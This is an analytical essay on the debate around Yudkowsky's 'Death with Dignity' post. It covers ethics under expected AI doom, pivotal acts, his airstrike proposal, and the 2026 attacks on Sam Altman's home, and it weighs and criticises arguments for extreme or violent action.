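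The 2022 text explains better than the 2008 essays why lying would hurt in this particular emergency. The 2008 essays ask readers to distrust their own judgement, which confident people rarely do. Q4 of the 2022 text also gives them a practical reason not to lie, because they will need others to believe them if a real chance appears.

Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, read the post in a way that restores some of the earlier caution. According to a commenter's paraphrase, Leahy thinks that you are not a god who can do the full utilitarian calculation, that an act far from normal behaviour that looks bad to a lot of people probably is bad, and that people should default to being about three-quarters utilitarian. Nardo mostly agreed with this interpretation. Another reader, Peter McCluskey, had strongly disliked the post, but Leahy's defence of its key point partly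 changed his mind. Leahy's version seems safer than Yudkowsky's because it applies equally to people who are sure they have accounted for every consequence.

Others valued the warning as Yudkowsky wrote it. One commenter upvoted the post partly because it might stop people from doing "really dumb unethical things out of desperation". Bensinger thought many people made a habit of saying false things for strategic reasons, and that the post would help them.

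### "Naive consequentialism"

People who defend ethical rules in this way often call the mistake "naive consequentialism", meaning judging an act by its direct and obvious effects while ignoring others, such as lost trust or other people copying the act. In October 2025, a LessWrong writer complained that the phrase had become a way to end arguments. Someone who has already decided that they are hopelessly biased in favour of breaking rules can dismiss any argument for breaking one without examining it.

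The writer argued that people can also be biased against breaking ethical rules. For example, someone who fears extinction from AI might have failed to interest the public in it. A friend then persuades them that the best way to slow AI down is to publish eye-catching articles about its water use and carbon emissions, though they don't think these are good reasons to oppose it. This person may well be biased against the plan, because they have little to gain personally from writing the articles and would lose their image of themselves as someone who cares about truth above all else. Other people also tend to judge rule-breakers harshly.

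Yudkowsky's own reasoning supports part of this objection. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he imagines minds that overestimate how much their self-serving acts harm others. He says they would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. So the rule a person needs depends on the direction of their bias, and the reluctant author of the water articles has a bias quite unlike a would-be dictator's.

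The remaining argument is about trust. If readers discovered that the author didn't believe the articles, they would have good reason to doubt the author's next warning about extinction. But how likely they are to find out, and how much it would matter, depends on the case, so calling the plan naive doesn't settle either question.

### Was the April Fools' answer a lie?

At the end of Q5, Yudkowsky says that people who might panic should have an easy line of retreat, and in Q6 he provides one by agreeing that the post is an April Fools' joke. A commenter said that if Yudkowsky believed things were this desperate and didn't clarify, they would count this as the kind of lie Q4 argues against. Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive. He said that if he claims to be a teapot, and everybody knows he isn't, we shouldn't use the same word for that as for misrepresenting whether you have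 a sexually transmitted disease. He added that April 1st is an unusually good day for saying things that can only be said with literally false statements.

The commenter asked what everybody supposedly knew in this case. When someone says "April fools" and then tells you what is really true, they are claiming to have stopped joking, so if they don't believe the second statement either, it's a lie. Another participant preferred to call it "collusion", like telling a friend you enjoyed their cooking because they would rather believe it. On this view, Yudkowsky was giving readers a way to dismiss the post if they needed to for the sake of their mental health.

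The teapot defence fails for the several readers who couldn't tell. Calling the answer collusion also brings it closer to the questioner's proposal in Q4 to tell people something false to keep them calm. In Yudkowsky's favour, he tells the questioner a few lines later to work out what is true, and anybody who had read the previous five answers had plenty of evidence. Bensinger, who defended the post, came to think that the line calling it a preview was a mistake because it sounded too plausible.

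## Can people who expect doom be trusted not to act on it?

Near the end of Q4, Yudkowsky says he is relatively safe to be around while the world is ending, because he sees no extreme and unethical act that would really save it. The questioner opens Q5 by asking what "relatively" means.

Yudkowsky admits that someone who didn't know what was coming, or who thought stopping it was somebody else's job, would be safer than he is. He claims only to be safe compared with other people who know the world is ending and think they should do something about it. He also tells readers not to take this as a promise to "play nice", though he mostly expects to, because he doesn't think there will be any worthwhile alternatives.

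Yudkowsky's statement is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. A promise would still bind him if he found an extreme option that he thought would work. His forecast rests on his refusal to give up his ethics for a plan that would fail, so everyone else has to rely on his judgement of what would fail. He deserves some credit for admitting this, since someone planning something terrible would readily make the promise.

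The questioner then points out that some of Yudkowsky's self-proclaimed fans don't seem even relatively safe. Yudkowsky replies that he failed to teach them whatever he knows, and that if he had understood this earlier he would have warned them not to try. He associates his own restraint with the libertarian-leaning science fiction fans he grew up among, who read books whose villains threw away their ethics at the first sign of trouble. But a reader can quickly adopt his estimate of doom without having had that upbringing.

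Some comments on the post suggest that he was right to worry. One reader could imagine a third world war being "a great thing", because the two sides would destroy each other's data centres and chip factories. Another replied that the delay would be brief. Nobody in the exchange proposed starting a war, but the first reader was considering only the direct and obvious effects.

Even if nearly all believers are harmless, someone may still act. If 10,000 people are convinced of doom and each has a one in 10,000 chance of turning violent because of it, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. So a typical believer may be trustworthy even if we can't trust every believer, and we can infer little about the group from Yudkowsky's assurance about himself.

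### Speaking plainly

The last objection in Q5 is that speaking plainly may drive fools to desperation. Yudkowsky replies that he tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that this didn't work particularly well, and that there were no plans left for panic to disrupt. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger, even though some who overheard behaved badly.

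This is compatible with Q3, where Yudkowsky tells people to have their breakdown in the bedroom or with a trusted friend. They can state the belief in public as long as they don't scream it. But the claim that there is nothing left for panic to disrupt is hard to reconcile with his worry, in the Hail Mary thread, about the reputations of people preparing for a miracle. If a desperate scheme can damage their work, so can a panic. His better argument is that silence does harm as well as speaking, though he doesn't estimate how much harm either does.

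The post upset people. One reader said it had made them cry, and guessed that thinking about doom hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers pretty badly. The reader proposed mental health guidance to raise humanity's chances. A climate activist replied that their movement had learned to reduce burnout by treating mental health as a resource, and had found that people don't need optimism to keep acting.

AI_WAIFU rejected the framing outright, calling it "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level, and feared that it would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". On this view, belief in doom is most likely to damage conduct by making people stop trying. Others had the opposite reaction. Besides the reader whom the post convinced to try alignment research, one with a well-paid job said that the thought of their family dying soon made preventing it seem more worthwhile than the job. The same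 reader added that if the chance of success were literally zero, they would probably go into art.

Bensinger thought that defying the odds could make people lose sight of reality, and that trying to die with dignity could make them lose motivation. He didn't recommend Yudkowsky's framing to everyone doing this kind of work, and later called the post a suboptimal way to introduce people to the view that p(doom) is very high.

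He wrote that in reply to Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. The essay had prompted Garfinkel to write a 2022 EA Forum post arguing that people gave Yudkowsky's views on AI risk too much weight. The post cited early predictions that had failed, including one that Yudkowsky's small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. On conduct, Garfinkel worried that if many people in the community wrongly believe AI will probably kill everyone soon, the belief itself can do serious harm.

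Bensinger agreed about the harm, but thought the believers were right and that the benefits of open discussion strongly outweighed the harm. He disputed much of Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky's record, but thought people deferred to Yudkowsky far too much, and wanted nearly all effective altruists to spend time working out their own views. That might also help with the problem of the fans, because someone who adopts Yudkowsky's conclusion without working it out may not have absorbed the cautions that came with it.

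### Pivotal acts

Two months after the "dignity" post, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One is that aligning a single system isn't enough, because somebody else will soon build an unaligned one. So he thinks the first developers with a powerful enough aligned AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

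Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal task is burning all the GPUs in the world, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. But he also says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" and his June 2022 post "AGI Ruin" are formally consistent. In Q4 of "Death with Dignity", he allows for an act that would really save the world but thinks nobody has one. In "AGI Ruin", he describes an extreme act that might save it, but only for somebody with an aligned AI, which nobody knows how to build. In both texts, the lack of a workable option holds people back. A lab that wrongly believed it had such an AI could read Q4 as permission, unless it also took Q2's advice to distrust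 plans that seem to work in theory.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, criticised the planning of pivotal acts in April 2022, the same month as the "dignity" post. He argued that intending such an act does damage long before anyone can carry it out. A company that means to shut down its rivals by force gives outsiders a reason to distrust it and race against it, and the plan can also harm relations inside the company. Critch didn't accept that one lab should prepare to stop dangerous AI alone just because somebody may have to stop it. He preferred to leave forceful intervention to outside institutions with a legitimate claim to act for the public.

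In Q4, Yudkowsky tells readers to count these harms from lost trust and imitation. They are also a reason to tell nobody about the plan, but his argument there against deception rules that out.

### Airstrikes and the law

In *TIME* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called on governments to impose an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, limit computing power, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk that the country would respond with nuclear weapons.

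On the EA Forum, one commenter said that when a prominent member of the community calls for pre-emptive strikes, it is time to take the rejection of naive utilitarianism seriously. Another supported Yudkowsky's proposal but thought it was a good time to remind people that a treaty "with teeth" doesn't justify private schemes that sound similarly extreme. This commenter referred readers to the "Death with Dignity" questions and answers for the reasons. The first commenter replied that the word "teeth" obscured the proposal, because Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never signed the treaty.

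Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He wrote that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance that declared it would strike a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal.

Belief in doom affects how much harm people will accept here. Suppose the policy halves the risk of extinction but adds a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, an expected loss of 2.5% of everyone alive. For someone who puts extinction at 99%, the policy saves an expected 49.5%. At 15% it saves 7.5%, still more than the expected loss, but at 2% it saves only 1%. If the policy cuts the risk by just a tenth, the expected loss is greater than the gain at 15% too. In the thread, a commenter who called the plan insane asked another,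 who thought a 15% risk would justify drastic measures, how likely war would be and how much of the AI risk the strikes would remove.

The case for treating lawful force differently from private violence doesn't depend on those numbers. Yudkowsky argues that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, because people can learn the rules and stay safe by obeying them. He added that lawfulness doesn't always separate right from wrong, and allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. Another commenter on the *TIME* article gave a reason that seems stronger. People who know that their estimate of doom is an outlier among experts should be wary of acting on it themselves, but it is much less bad for them to recommend extreme action to governments, which will also hear from experts nearer the middle. Leaving the decision to governments that hear a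 range of views is also a remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

Yudkowsky doesn't draw this distinction in the 2022 text. In its questions and answers he never mentions states, treaties or legitimate authority, and asks only whether an unethical act would save the world and what harm it would do. Some of those harms come mainly from private acts. A public proposal deceives nobody, others can reject it, and "what if everyone did that?" has a tolerable answer when the act is arguing for a law. So the commenter was right to cite the text against private extremism, but the text isn't evidence that the airstrike policy is wise, because a government can also be desperate and forget to count the consequences.

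### The attacks of 2026

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found him carrying kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him. According to the complaint, the document also discussed "our impending extinction", as OPB reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

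If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was at least part of his stated motive, but it may not be the whole explanation. After a July hearing, his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and the judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

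Other incidents are harder to connect with an expectation of doom. Gunfire struck Altman's home within days of the first attack, but Fortune (2026) reported that authorities had attributed only the first to hatred of AI. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft, which sounds like a personal grievance.

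Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the first attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. He described the suspect as a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI denied he was one of its activists. It said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The group condemned the attack and said everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones".

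The suspect's online essays cited Yudkowsky and Elon Musk, among others, according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. The citations are evidence of what he read, but they don't show that any particular text led him to act. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made a more limited claim than Tan, saying that doom-focused online circles can speed up the radicalisation of people who already suffer from anxiety or depression, even if the campaign groups never call for violence.

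Yudkowsky responded with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argued that violence against one executive, researcher or company would not change where AI was heading, because others would take over the work. Even the head of Google DeepMind would be replaced if he tried to shut it down. Yudkowsky argued that a ban has to work everywhere, so only states acting together can impose one. He wished Altman neither "fire in the night" nor fear of any violence beyond the lawful force that everyone lives under.

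Yudkowsky also still defended plain speech. He wrote that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, and that they do ask. But nobody can expect them to succeed every time, he argued, given how common mental illness is, and society shouldn't let the most unstable listener decide what people may discuss. This argument is more persuasive than the one in Q5, which depended on there being nothing left to lose. By 2026 he had a treaty to campaign for, and he thought the attack had harmed the campaign.

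The evidence that violence backfires is weaker than Yudkowsky implies. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protests and then rated the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, while violent protest lowered it by 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so the experiments can't distinguish a small harm from no effect. After reviewing the wider literature, the commenter was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work but only 40% confident that it backfires. A critic objected that such studies miss violent groups' power to intimidate people and that few researchers would want to publish the opposite result, but neither objection is evidence that firebombing a house would slow AI down.

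Several readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky had argued mainly from effectiveness. Another commenter suggested that the attacker may have reasoned that getting rid of Altman would gain time, because Altman was helping to drive the race. Yudkowsky said that killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, but a person who reasons this way thinks the victim is part of the problem. Telling them that the plan won't work invites them to look for a better one.

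Some people asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked. Yudkowsky denied having said it would be, and linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, his 2008 essay on why people shouldn't trust themselves to make that kind of exception. Others in AI safety said outright that trying to murder Altman was evil for the same reasons murder usually is, but admitted this was unlikely to persuade anyone already contemplating it.
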